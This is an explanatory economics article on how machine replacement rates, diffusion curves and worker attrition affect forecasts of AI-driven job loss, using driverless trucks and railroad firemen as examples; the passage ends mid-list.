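# How the replacement rate of machines should shape forecasts of AI job loss

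## Machines, software and the speed of job loss

The replacement rate of machines is the share of equipment in use that owners replace each year. It matters for forecasts of job loss from artificial intelligence (AI) because some AI can take over a worker's task only if it is built into a new machine, while other AI runs on computers that firms already own. A forecast that treats the two alike will probably get the speed of job loss wrong for at least one.

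However well self-driving software works, it can replace a driver only in a truck that somebody has built, fitted out and paid for. Aurora Innovation, an American company that develops self-driving systems for freight, launched its second generation of driverless trucks in July 2026. Roush Industries fits Aurora's equipment to ordinary International LT tractors. According to TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), Roush expected to be delivering 20 trucks a week by the end of the year, when Aurora planned to have a fleet of 200. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* gives the target as a rate of 1,000 trucks a year.

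Deploying an AI support agent, a program that answers customers' questions by chat or telephone, involves no such wait. A company that wants one already has the computers, phone lines and customer records, and it rents the computing power for the AI model. Once the program works for one group of customers, the company can switch it on for the rest within weeks.

### Stocks, replacement and jobs

The capital stock is all the equipment, buildings and software in use at a given time. A machine's service life is the number of years its owners normally use it before retiring it, and its replacement rate is roughly one divided by that number. Trucks that last ten years have a replacement rate of about a tenth a year.

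Displacement is the loss of a job's work to a machine or program, whether or not the employer dismisses anyone. Attrition is workers leaving an occupation voluntarily, by retiring or changing occupations. A layoff is a dismissal because the employer no longer has work for the person.

Suppose a trucking company has 100 drivers and 100 trucks that each last ten years. It replaces about 10 trucks a year, so if every new truck is driverless, it displaces about 10 jobs a year. If 10 drivers retire or change occupation that year anyway, the company only has to stop hiring. If only four leave, it lays off six, although displacement is the same in both cases. Now suppose a support department of 100 people hands half its work to an AI agent within three months. The company then has 50 more people than it needs, and few departments lose half their staff through attrition in a single quarter.

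### Embodied technology and software automation

Economists call a technology embodied if a firm can use it only by buying a new machine that contains it. The idea owes much to the American economist Robert Solow, who in 1957 had proposed what became the standard way of measuring technical progress. In that earlier framework, output is

y = zF(k, l)

where k is capital, l is labor and z is the state of technology. When z rises, every machine and every worker produces more, the old machines as much as the new. In 1960 Solow objected to this assumption himself. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, quote the passage, in which he compared progress of this sort to time-and-motion study, a reorganization of work that leaves the tools alone. Many if not most innovations, he wrote, "need to be embodied in new kinds of durable equipment" before they have any effect.

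Solow's 1960 model therefore takes progress out of z and puts it into the making of machines. Output is now simply F(k, l), and the capital stock changes according to

dk/dt = iq − δk

where i is investment, δ (delta) is the rate at which equipment wears out and q is the amount of effective equipment that one unit of investment buys. If inventors double q, the machines already in place stay exactly as they were. Only new purchases count double, and if firms buy nothing (i = 0), the invention has no effect on output at all. The stock at any moment is the sum of past purchases, each weighted by the technology of its year and by the wear it has suffered since. Economists call each year's purchases a vintage.

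Greenwood and Jovanovic give two facts that fit this picture better than the 1957 one. The price of capital goods relative to consumption goods fell by about 4 percent a year in the postwar United States, which they read as a sign that new machines were steadily improving. The best plants in an industry are also two, three or more times as productive as the average plant, as one would expect if the industry uses equipment of many ages.

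Software automation, meaning automation that runs on equipment the firm already has or can rent, is closer to Solow's 1957 model. When a developer improves an AI model, every customer can use the improvement at once, on old laptops as well as new ones. But Solow's model also assumes that progress costs nothing to put into practice, which is not true of software. Greenwood and Jovanovic distinguish the cost of inventing a technology, which society pays once, from the cost of implementing it, which each user pays and which includes training workers and managers. They cite an estimate by Jovanovic that implementation costs in the United States exceed research costs by about 20 to 1. A firm that installs an AI support agent avoids the cost of new machines, but it still has to connect the program to its records, rewrite its procedures and train the remaining staff, and somebody else has to build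 the data centers.

### The diffusion curve

Even a technology that needs no durable machine takes time to spread. The classic case is hybrid corn, seed from crossed lines that yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than the open-pollinated corn American farmers had grown before. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each state and district. Economists now call these diffusion curves. Use of the technology rises slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limit. Griliches described each district's curve by its starting date, slope and ceiling, and explained the differences between districts largely by profit.

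Griliches gives a plainer account for scientists in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960). Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had hybrids on a tenth of their corn acreage in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas with the largest market. Once the seed was available, farmers switched faster where yields were already high, because the same percentage gain there meant more bushels per acre. The ceiling on hybrids' share of corn acreage was close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt by 1959, but only about 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where hybrids were not profitable on the poorer land.

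Farmers sow corn every year, so they could switch to hybrid seed without waiting for an old machine to wear out. Doubt held them back, and almost no farmer planted his whole acreage with hybrids the first time he tried them. Yet Griliches found the same S-shaped curve in the spread of combines, corn pickers and other farm machines that last for years. A forecaster therefore cannot infer from the shape of a diffusion curve whether slow replacement or slow learning caused the delay.

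Edwin Mansfield, another American economist, followed 12 innovations in industrial equipment across 4 industries in a 1961 paper. He found that it took 5 to 10 years on average for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation, as Metcalfe recounts in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*. Mansfield's later survey, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that it generally took more than 10 years for all the major firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing to do so. Profitability and the size of the investment accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in how fast innovations spread. Mansfield also tested whether the durability of equipment affected the speed, but including it did not improve the explanation.

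That result counts against the view that long-lived machines alone explain slow adoption. But Mansfield's sample was only twelve innovations, and he timed each firm's first use, which need not wait until all its old machines are due for replacement. Full replacement takes much longer. Of 30 randomly chosen railroads that he studied later, over 70 percent took more than eight years to switch fully to diesel locomotives, and a tenth took more than 14. Economists disagree about why diesels spread slowly. The usual explanation is investment in older machines, but *Competitive Diffusion* attributes the slow spread to the cost of passing information between firms. Full replacement matters more for jobs than first use, because a railroad with a single diesel still ran its other trains on steam, and employment depends on how much of the work the new machines do.

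### The logistic equation

The S-curve that both Griliches and Mansfield fitted is the logistic curve, which comes from one short equation:

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

Here a is the share of eventual adoption that has already happened, between 0 and 1, t is time in years, and κ (kappa) sets the speed. Growth depends on a because others copy existing users, and on 1 − a because only those who have not yet adopted can still do so. The product a(1 − a) is about 0.01 at 1 percent or 99 percent adoption and peaks at 0.25 at 50 percent, so adoption rises fastest at the midpoint, at a rate of κ/4 a year.

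The odds of adoption, a/(1 − a), grow exponentially at rate κ. They are 1 to 9 at 10 percent adoption and 9 to 1 at 90 percent, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so adoption takes about 4.4/κ years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

Levy Yeyati (2026) compares two speeds of AI adoption in *Too fast to adjust*. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent when the speed parameter κ is 0.30, and 4.4 years when κ is 1. He assumes that AI eventually automates 35 percent of all labor tasks, measured in workers, so total displacement is the same at both speeds. Annual displacement peaks at 0.35 × κ/4, which is about 2.6 percent of the workforce at the slower speed and almost 9 percent at the faster one.

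The speed still matters a great deal to displaced workers, because retraining can help only a limited number of them each year. In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, it can return at most 2.6 percent of the workforce to jobs annually. On the faster path, 26 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force for good, compared with 8 percent on the slower path. Both the 35 percent and the retraining capacity are assumptions, and halving that capacity raises the shares who leave for good to 45 percent on the faster path and 24 percent on the slower one.

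For an embodied technology, the replacement rate limits κ. Suppose machines last ten years, and owners neither enlarge the stock nor scrap working machines early. Even if every new machine carries the technology, its share of the stock can rise by only about ten percentage points a year. Since the logistic curve rises by κ/4 a year at its midpoint, κ cannot exceed 0.4, and going from 10 to 90 percent takes at least 11 years. A κ of 1 would require owners to replace a quarter of the stock each year. Software automation has no such limit, so a fast curve that is plausible for support agents may be impossible for trucks.

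The equation also treats κ as a constant, though Metcalfe sees no particular reason why it should be. Makers improve a product and cut its price while it spreads, and a shortage of manufacturing capacity can slow adoption. Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a curve in which time drives adoption. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which adoption depended directly on profit, as the seed got better and cheaper. The problem is more serious for AI, because its quality and price change within months. A κ that fits the first two years of adoption may therefore be a poor guide to the next ten.

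### The disagreement over speed

Forecasters of AI job loss differ by decades. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, describes an "alarmed" camp, which expects AI to substitute for a large part of white-collar labor within roughly a decade, and a "patient" camp, which expects the change to take several decades or longer. The two often have different kinds of work in mind. The alarmed reason mainly from jobs that people do at a computer, such as law, finance and programming, and their case leaves construction and food service workers likely safe for the immediate future. The patient rely on the history of physical technology, such as the electrification of factories, which took more than forty years because owners had to redesign the factory floor. Both could be right about their own examples. But they also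 disagree about office work, because the patient point to AI errors that people must check and company data scattered across old systems, which would slow even an AI legal assistant that needs no new machine. Many of the patient still accept that customer service jobs will decline significantly within fifteen years. The alarmed do not always keep to office work either. Tawil's list of the occupations they see under threat includes truck drivers, although a firm that wants to replace its drivers must first buy self-driving trucks.

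## How fast a stock of machines is replaced

The number of self-driving trucks that trucking firms buy in a year depends on how many old trucks they retire and on whether their fleets are growing. The same holds for any stock of machines:

purchases = retirements + growth of the stock

The United States has 289 million cars and light trucks, and owners scrap 4.5 percent of them, or about 13 million, each year, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). Buyers registered a little over 16 million new vehicles in 2024, so the stock grew by about 3 million, or 1 percent. Sales have barely changed since, and Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts 16.1 million for 2026. At that pace, carmakers would need about 18 years to sell as many vehicles as Americans already have.

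### From purchases to the fleet share

An embodied technology enters the stock through purchases, so the calculation starts with the purchase share, s, which is the share of a year's new machines that carry the technology. The fleet share, f, is the share of all machines in use that carry it. If every machine lasts exactly L years and the stock stays the same size, owners buy 1/L of the stock each year, and the machines in use are simply those they bought in the last L years. The fleet share in year t is therefore the average purchase share over those years:

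f(t) = [s(t) + s(t−1) + … + s(t−L+1)] / L

Suppose machines last nine years and the new type's share of purchases rises evenly from 10 percent in year one to 100 percent in year ten. In year ten, the oldest machines still running date from year two, so the new type's share of the fleet is the average of 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 100, which is 60 percent. That share reaches 100 percent only in year 18, when the last machines of the old type, bought in year nine, leave service.

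The purchase share passes 50 percent in year five, and the fleet share reaches that level in year nine. The fleet share changes each year by [s(t) − s(t−L)]/L, because machines bought this year replace those bought L years ago. In the example, it rises fastest in years nine and ten, by ten percentage points a year. The rise cannot exceed 1/L, or about 11 points a year, unless owners retire machines early.

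Steady growth makes little difference. If the stock grows by 2 percent a year, owners buy about 12 percent of it annually instead of 11, and the fleet share in year ten is 61 percent instead of 60.

The purchase share matters far more, and it often rises more slowly than in the example. The North American Council for Freight Efficiency, a trucking research group, tracks the use of fuel-saving powertrain options such as automated manual transmissions. Seger reports in *Will autonomous vehicles take truck drivers' jobs?* that adoption rose from about 15 percent in 2003 to nearly 55 percent in 2023. Fleets that keep long-haul trucks for nine years could have replaced them all twice in that time. Slow replacement therefore cannot explain the delay, most of which must come from what buyers chose.

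### Machines that last for different lengths of time

Real machines do not all retire on the same birthday. A survival curve, S(a), gives the share of machines that are still in use at age a. If P is the number of machines that owners buy in a year, the fleet share becomes a weighted average over all ages:

f(t) = Σ S(a) P(t−a) s(t−a) / Σ S(a) P(t−a)

The numerator is the number of surviving machines that have the technology, and the denominator is the number of all surviving machines. If machines have a fixed life, S(a) is 1 until age L and 0 afterwards. If purchases are also steady, the expression reduces to the simple average.

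The table below uses the same rising purchase share as before and three survival curves, all with an average life of nine years. Every figure is a percentage.

| Year | Purchase share | Fleet share if every machine lasts 9 years | Fleet share if a third last 6 years, a third 9 and a third 12 | Fleet share if one machine in nine retires each year, whatever its age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
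| 10 | 100 | 60 | 57 | 45 |
| 15 | 100 | 93 | 90 | 69 |
| 18 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 78 |
| 21 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 |

Moderate variation in how long machines last changes the first ten years very little. It mainly makes the final stage of replacement take longer, because some of the last machines of the old type happen to be long-lived. The last column shows an extreme case in which a new machine is as likely to retire as an old one, so owners use part of each year's purchases to replace machines that already have the technology.

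### A test on car safety features

Electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a skid, has spread through most of the American car fleet. Carmakers introduced it in the 1995 model year, and US rules have required it on new light-duty vehicles since September 2011. In *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), the Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that collects insurers' data, matched the equipment of each model to national registration records. The feature was standard or optional on 37 percent of new models in 2004 and on 80 percent of all registered vehicles in 2023.

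That figure provides a check on the formula. Dividing a stock of 289 million vehicles by annual sales of 16 million gives a life of 18 years. The calculation assumes that the purchase share rose evenly to 37 percent in 2004 and then to 100 percent in 2012. If every vehicle lasts exactly 18 years, the fleet share in 2023 would be 91 percent. If owners instead scrap one vehicle in 18 each year regardless of age, it would be 65 percent. The true figure lies between the two, as expected, because owners rarely scrap cars young but don't scrap them all at 18 either.

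The inputs are rough because 37 percent is a share of models, not sales. For 2004, the fixed-life formula gives a fleet share of 11 percent, while the institute found 7 percent. The difference is probably because the first models with stability control sold in small numbers.

The fixed-life estimate is least accurate for the last vehicles to be replaced. Assuming a fixed life, the feature would reach 95 percent of vehicles by 2025, but the institute expects that level in 2034. The institute's method is closer to a survival curve. It measures how fast registrations of each model year shrink from one age to the next, averages this over 30 years of data and applies the result to future vehicles. It then fits a curve that can approach 100 percent but never reach it, so part of the long tail comes from the choice of curve. The institute acknowledges that nobody knows how long the last 5 percent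 will take, since no feature has yet reached every vehicle and some people keep old cars as collectables.

When fewer than half of vehicles had stability control, Automotive Fleet reported an earlier forecast by the institute that 95 percent would have it by 2029, 34 years after its introduction. The forecast date is now five years later, in 2034.

Features that arrived later are much further behind. The table sets the institute's figures for three of them beside those for stability control.

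| Feature | First model year | New models with it as standard, 2023 | Registered vehicles with it, 2023 | Forecast year for 95% of vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 1995 | 100% | 80% (including vehicles that offered it as an option) | 2034 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | 98% | 57% | 2040 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 78% | 28% | 2045 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centering | 2014 | 23% | 5% | after 2050 |

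Emergency braking is the most useful comparison for a technology that is already common on new machines. Twenty carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all their new vehicles by September 2022, but a year later only 28 percent of registered vehicles had it. According to the National Safety Council, the institute projected in its 2025 update that the share would reach 55 percent by 2029, 23 years after the first car with the feature. Emergency braking was available on 36 percent of vehicles, but only 28 percent had it because many buyers did not pay for the option. A forecaster who applies the formula to what manufacturers offer rather than what customers buy will overestimate the fleet share.

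Cars are also lasting longer, which pushes all these dates back. The average American car or light truck was 10.4 years old in 2008 and 12.6 in 2024, and it reached 13 years for the first time in early 2026, according to Herald Economy's *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), a Korean newspaper article that draws on Japan's Nikkei. The article attributes the increase to high prices and loan rates for new cars, along with better durability. The institute assumes in its forecasts that scrapping will slowly decline. It also found in earlier work that cars with stability control stay on the road longer than those without it, so a valuable technology can slow the turnover that spreads it.

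### How long trucks last

Truck owners run their vehicles much harder than motorists do, and replace them sooner. *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy* (Taylor and Waschik, 2022), which builds on work for the US Department of Transportation, puts the useful life of a Class 8 tractor, the heavy truck that pulls a trailer, at about one million miles or 11 years. Tractors last about nine years on long-haul routes and perhaps 15 on short-haul routes. These figures are careful estimates rather than measurements, based on registration data and a 2019 telephone call with the president of ACT Research, a firm that forecasts truck sales. The paper also cites about two million tractor-trailers in the United States and sales of about 200,000 new tractors a year, which implies a similar life of ten years.

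The two economists use the nine-year life as the formula above does, so each firm that has begun to adopt driverless trucks converts a ninth of its fleet every year. On their fastest path, 95 percent of firms have begun within ten years, and 48 percent of the long-haul fleet is driverless in year ten. They assume that only 80 percent of long-haul driving can ever be automated, because drivers will still have to accompany some loads, such as hazardous materials. The 48 percent is 60 percent of that maximum, as in the worked example.

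A truck's useful life of 11 years can be split between owners. Large fleets buy trucks new and trade them in after some years, and someone else uses them for the rest. ACT Research's *The Economics of Freight* therefore counts trucks in three ways: those still with their first owner, those that do most of the regular freight work, and all those still in the market. The average age also depends on which trucks are counted. Trucks in the American Transportation Research Institute's survey of carriers, *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), were 3.6 years old on average in 2025. The average for all American Class 8 tractors is 6.3 years, the highest in over a decade, according to FleetOwner's *Survival of the smartest* (2026).

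When a fleet buys the same number of trucks every year, its average truck is half as old as the trucks it trades in. An average age of 3.6 years suggests trade-in after about seven years, and an average of 6.3 suggests that trucks leave the market after 12 or 13. Both estimates are probably a little high for normal times, since fleets have been putting off purchases. The trade-in cycle varies with the work. Carriers that combine small shipments from many customers use mostly day cabs, which have no bunk, and ATRI notes that these trucks cover fewer miles a year and that their owners keep them longer.

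The choice between seven years and 12 makes a large difference to a forecast. A fleet that trades in its trucks after seven years could be fully driverless seven years after it stops buying conventional ones, but the country as a whole would take longer because smaller firms would still be using the old trucks. ATRI finds that small fleets rely on cheaper used equipment, so they will probably be among the last to get driverless trucks.

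### Why the work share runs ahead of the fleet share

Drivers' jobs depend on the miles trucks drive, and some trucks drive more than others. The work share of driverless trucks, meaning the share of truck-miles they cover, will therefore differ from their fleet share.

Taylor and Waschik's figures for truck service life allow a rough estimate of the gap. A long-haul truck that runs a million miles in nine years averages about 111,000 miles a year, and a short-haul truck that takes 15 years averages about 67,000. If long-haul trucks make up 29 percent of all tractors, as Taylor and Waschik estimate, they cover about 41 percent of the miles. The average over both groups is about 80,000 miles a year, close to the 85,991 miles per truck that ATRI's carriers reported for 2025, so the estimate is at least about the right size.

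Most people in the industry expect driverless trucks to take the long routes first, because motorways are simpler to drive than city streets. In that case, driverless trucks will cover 14 percent of the miles when they are 10 percent of all tractors. When they have replaced every long-haul truck, they will be 29 percent of tractors and cover 41 percent of the miles. If replacement adds about nine points a year to their share of the fleet, that 12-point gap equals a little more than a year of replacement. A forecast that estimates job loss from the number of trucks would be late by about that much.

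The estimate assumes that a truck drives the same distance every year, but trucks tend to drive less as they age. Taylor and Waschik say that annual mileage drops sharply once a tractor passes about a million miles, and many trucks move to lighter duty before that, when their first owner sells them. As an illustration, a truck might drive 120,000 miles in each of its first five years and a total of 400,000 in the remaining six, which again makes a million in 11 years. If every new truck were driverless from now on, after five years driverless trucks would be 45 percent of the fleet and would cover 60 percent of the miles. The size of this 15-point gap depends on the assumed mileages.

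Because trucks are driven less as they age, the long tail of the survival curve also matters less for jobs than for road safety. A 20-year-old truck counts as much as a new one in the registration records, but it may hardly be driven. Of ACT Research's three counts of trucks, the one covering those that do most of the regular work is the best guide to employment.

Driverless trucks need no rest breaks, so each could cover more miles than any truck with a driver, which would widen the gap. But ACT Research expects that fleets may keep driverless trucks longer to recover a higher purchase price. The trucks would then stay on the long routes past the age at which owners now sell them, and the next round of replacement would come later. ACT Research also lists technology upgrades among the things that could alter the cycle, and a fleet that wants the newest sensors might well sell sooner.

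### What a freight slump does to replacement

A replacement rate of one-ninth a year is an average over good years and bad ones. Bad years are common in trucking, where ACT Research observes that freight rarely grows for more than two years before it weakens. Purchases swing far more than the stock does, which follows from the identity at the start of this section. A fleet that keeps its trucks for nine years normally buys 11.1 percent of its stock each year. If it cuts its stock by 2.4 percent in a year, it still retires 11.1 percent but buys only 8.7 percent, so its purchases fall by more than a fifth.

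American carriers did something similar in 2025. ATRI's survey, reported in Trucks, Parts, Service's *Truck operating costs hit all-time high in 2025*, found that they cut their truck counts by 2.4 percent and left another 10 percent of trucks without drivers. New registrations of medium and heavy trucks (Classes 6 to 8) fell by 24 percent, and registrations by freight companies fell by 38 percent (S&P Global, 2026). The match with the calculation is partly luck, because the two sources cover different trucks and because firms also kept trucks they would normally have traded in. S&P Global cites the 25 percent tariff on imported trucks as a main reason for the delay, along with uncertain freight demand.

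Carriers could put off buying new trucks without much trouble. ATRI reports that new heavy-truck sales had been falling since early 2023, but average truck age was still low and many trucks that firms had already paid for were parked. Firms drove the rest more, which raised miles per truck 4 percent, from 82,677 to 85,991. Repair and maintenance costs per mile rose 8.6 percent as a result.

A slump like this lowers the maximum rate at which driverless trucks can enter the fleet. If all new trucks had been driverless in a year when purchases fell by 24 percent, their share of the fleet would have risen by about 8 percentage points instead of 11, and by about 7 points at the freight companies whose registrations fell by 38 percent. Driver numbers can fall in the same year for reasons unrelated to automation. Employment in long-distance trucking was still below its 2024 level in the first half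 of 2026, according to ATRI, although there were hardly any driverless trucks on the road.

Firms eventually make at least some of the purchases they put off. S&P Global expects the size of the pullback to make a catch-up more likely, and heavy-truck orders recovered in the second quarter of 2026. ATRI attributes part of the recovery to firms that want trucks before stricter US limits on nitrogen oxide emissions start in 2027, and cautions that buyers may still cancel or defer some of those orders. A catch-up helps a new technology spread only if the technology is on sale at the time. Nearly all the trucks that carriers buy in this catch-up will have a human driver, and with a nine-year life, those in long-haul use will run until about 2035.

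## When fewer jobs means layoffs and when it means fewer hires

How many drivers carriers dismiss as they buy driverless trucks depends on how many leave of their own accord. An accounting identity connects the two:

new hires = employment this year − employment last year + attrition rate × employment last year

The first two terms give the change in the number of jobs, and the last gives the number of people who left during the year. If the result is positive, employers hire that many people. If it is negative, the cuts exceed the departures, and employers lay off the difference.

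Taylor and Waschik apply the identity to long-haul trucking. In their baseline, which has no driverless trucks, the number of long-haul drivers rises by 10,355, from 559,683 in 2020 to 570,038 in 2021. At an attrition rate of 10.5 percent, firms must also replace 58,766 drivers who leave, so they hire 69,121 in total, about 85 percent of them as replacements. If the number of jobs had fallen by 10,355 instead, firms would still have hired 48,411 people.

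The layoff threshold follows from the same identity. Let v be the attrition rate and c the year's cut in jobs as a share of last year's employment. Dividing every term by last year's employment gives

new hires / employment last year = v − c

Layoffs begin when c is greater than v, so the threshold is the attrition rate, which is about 10.5 percent a year for truck drivers. Each year's cut has to be measured against the workforce at the start of that year, which matters when a decline lasts many years. A cut of 9 drivers from a workforce of 100 is below the threshold, but the same cut from a workforce of 50 is 18 percent, well above it.

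### Three rates that forecasters confuse

The most quoted figure about truck drivers, a turnover rate of around 90 percent, comes from surveys by the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade group. Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023), in *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?*, averaged the results from 1996 to 2023 and found annual turnover of 92.7 percent at large truckload carriers, which haul full trailers long distances between customers. Their drivers have irregular schedules, long weeks and little certainty about when they will next be home. Turnover was only 11.8 percent among long-distance drivers at less-than-truckload carriers, which combine small shipments and mostly run between their own terminals, and 15 percent at private fleets, which belong to retailers and manufacturers. Long-distance truckload carriers employ only about a fifth of American tractor-trailer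 drivers, so the 90 percent figure was never typical of the occupation.

A carrier may fill the same seat several times in a year, so a turnover rate of 93 percent does not mean that 93 of every 100 drivers leave. Burks and colleagues cite a study of one carrier's training program, in which only 35 percent of new drivers stayed the full year required for free training.

Many drivers who quit go to work for another carrier. Each move creates a vacancy at one firm and fills one at another, so the number of driving jobs open to newcomers stays the same. For this reason, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out moves between employers within an occupation when it counts openings, according to its fact sheet *Occupational openings and separations*.

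A single truckload carrier could still shrink through turnover. If it stopped hiring, it could lose a large part of its drivers within a year without dismissing anyone, and most could find driving jobs at other carriers. If all carriers stopped hiring, those jobs would not be available. The occupation as a whole can therefore shrink without layoffs only as fast as drivers leave it.

*Occupational separations* (Wolf and Lockard, 2018) describes how the bureau measures those departures. The bureau adds people who leave the labor force, for example to retire or study, to people who transfer to a different occupation. For the first group, it uses a monthly household survey to count people who were in the labor force for four months and out of it in the same four months a year later. For the second, it counts people who moved between 22 broad occupational groups, such as from transport to construction.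 It ignores moves within a group partly because survey answers about occupation are unreliable. In one comparison, survey answers differed from employers' records on a worker's detailed occupation 42 percent of the time and on the broad group 19 percent of the time.

The 10.5 percent that Taylor and Waschik use comes from Bureau of Labor Statistics projections. They describe the leavers as drivers who retired, but the rate also includes those who changed occupation. More recent figures give nearly the same result. According to the bureau's *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, there were 2,235,100 drivers in 2024, and the bureau expects 237,600 openings a year until 2034. Growth accounts for about 8,900 of them. The other 228,700 replace drivers who leave the occupation, which is 10.0 percent of average employment over the decade.

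Retirements alone account for far fewer departures. The bureau's older method, which comes close to measuring them, compared the size of each age group in an occupation five years apart and counted a departure only if the group had shrunk. It therefore missed young people who left and were replaced by other young people. For 2014 to 2024, this method gave an average replacement rate of 23.5 percent across all occupations, or about 2.4 percent a year. Wolf and Lockard point out that this rate would mean an average worker spends 42 years in one occupation, which is one reason the bureau dropped the method.

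### A worked example

Suppose trucks last nine years, carriers buy only driverless ones from now on, and freight does not grow. Suppose also that a fifth of the driving will always need a driver, as Taylor and Waschik assume for long-haul work. Carriers then replace a ninth of the fleet each year, which cuts 8.9 percent of the original jobs (a ninth of 80 percent). Attrition is 10.5 percent of the remaining drivers each year. The table shows what happens to 100 drivers over the nine years.

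| Year | Drivers at start of year | Jobs cut | Drivers who leave | New hires | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 8.9 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 73.3 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 64.4 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 55.6 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 46.7 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 37.8 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 28.9 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 5.9 |
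| Total | | 80 | 60.9 | 2.3 | 21.4 |

For two years, carriers cut jobs quickly but still hire a few people. Layoffs start in the third year and grow every year after that, because carriers cut the same number of jobs each year while fewer drivers remain who could leave. In the ninth year, the jobs they cut equal 31 percent of the remaining workforce, about three times the layoff threshold. By the end, carriers have laid off about 21 of the original 100 drivers.

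Trucks would have to last about 34 years for attrition to cover the job cuts in every year, including the last. A forecast based only on the first year would put the minimum at 7.6 years, since 80 percent divided by 7.6 is 10.5 percent, and would miss layoffs in later years.

The choice of attrition rate has a large effect on the result:

| Attrition rate used | Rate per year | Layoffs per 100 original drivers |
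|---|---|---|
| Older replacement rate, close to retirements alone | 2.4% | 66 |
| Departures from the occupation, 2024–34 projections | 10.0% | 23 |
| Departures from the occupation, Taylor and Waschik | 10.5% | 21 |
| Turnover at large truckload carriers | 92.7% | 0 |

Someone who counts only retirements will predict three times too many layoffs, and someone who uses the turnover of truckload carriers will predict none.

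The assumption that every new truck is driverless from the first year is extreme. If the driverless share of purchases instead rises evenly from 10 percent in year one to 100 percent in year ten, as in the earlier example, carriers still cut 80 of every 100 jobs, but over 18 years. Layoffs begin only in year nine and total about 8 per 100 drivers, less than half as many as before. In Taylor and Waschik's simulations, only the fastest of three adoption paths produces any layoffs.

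Freight growth of 2 percent a year reduces layoffs in the nine-year example only from 21 to about 17 per 100 drivers. The new trucks that carry the extra loads are driverless too, so growth creates driving jobs only in the fifth of the work that needs a driver.

### How reliable is the attrition rate?

The example holds the attrition rate at 10.5 percent, but people leave an occupation more readily when other employers are hiring. Turnover at large truckload carriers fell to 39 percent in early 2010, after the financial crisis, and was back at 106 percent by the spring of 2012. These figures count departures from firms, so they are only indirect evidence about departures from the occupation. But a driver who hesitates to change employers in a recession will probably hesitate to change occupations too. Carriers that cut jobs during a recession would therefore reach the layoff threshold sooner.

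The way the bureau counts departures creates errors in both directions, and nobody knows which is larger. It counts people who leave for any reason, so the rate includes some drivers who were dismissed or who failed the medical examination that federal rules require every two years. Counting them as attrition makes the threshold look too high. But the bureau does not count a truck driver who becomes a bus driver, because both jobs are in the same broad group, even though the move frees a truck-driving job.

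When carriers stop hiring, the workforce will also age. More drivers will be close to retirement, but older people change occupations less often, and there will be no newcomers, who are especially likely to quit. The rate at which drivers leave could therefore rise or fall.

Some people in the industry argue that a driver shortage would make driverless trucks less harmful to drivers, because many of those displaced could fill empty seats. The American Trucking Associations predicted in 2019 that carriers would be 160,000 drivers short by 2028. Burks and colleagues find little evidence of a long-term shortage. They argue that managers at truckload carriers see one because they have to replace so many drivers who quit. A 2005 forecast predicted a shortfall of 111,000 drivers by 2014 unless the market adjusted, which it did. Truckload carriers raised pay in 2014, and more people from groups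 that had rarely driven trucks took up the work. A training course takes only six or seven weeks, so higher pay can attract new drivers within months. The seats that carriers expect to be empty may therefore be full by the time driverless trucks arrive.

The confusion between firms and occupations can also occur between occupations and the whole economy. If only trucking is shrinking, a driver who becomes a builder reduces the number of people who need driving jobs and fills a job the construction firm needed to fill anyway. But if AI cuts jobs in many occupations at once, a move from one shrinking occupation to another only shifts the surplus of workers, just as a move between two shrinking carriers does. The threshold for the whole economy is then much closer to the rate at which people leave the labor force than to 10.5 percent. An occupational attrition rate is therefore safe for a forecast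 about driverless trucks alone, but could be badly misleading in a forecast of AI job loss across the economy.

### The railroad firemen

An employer that has more workers than work can also keep them. American railroads did so for decades after they bought diesel locomotives. The fireman on a steam locomotive kept the boiler supplied with fuel and water, which a diesel engine did not need, but in 1937 the railroads agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most diesel locomotives. By the late 1950s, steam had almost disappeared, but the railroads had not laid off the firemen. In 1959 the railroads gave notice that they wanted to run freight and yard trains without firemen.

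The union resisted, and in August 1963, with a national strike close, Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitration board's award in November 1963 allowed the railroads to end up to 90 percent of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. What happened to each fireman depended on his seniority:

- Firemen with less than two years' service could be dismissed with severance pay.
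- Those with two to ten years were to get an offer of another comparable railroad job, with their earnings guaranteed for up to five years. A man who refused it left with severance pay.
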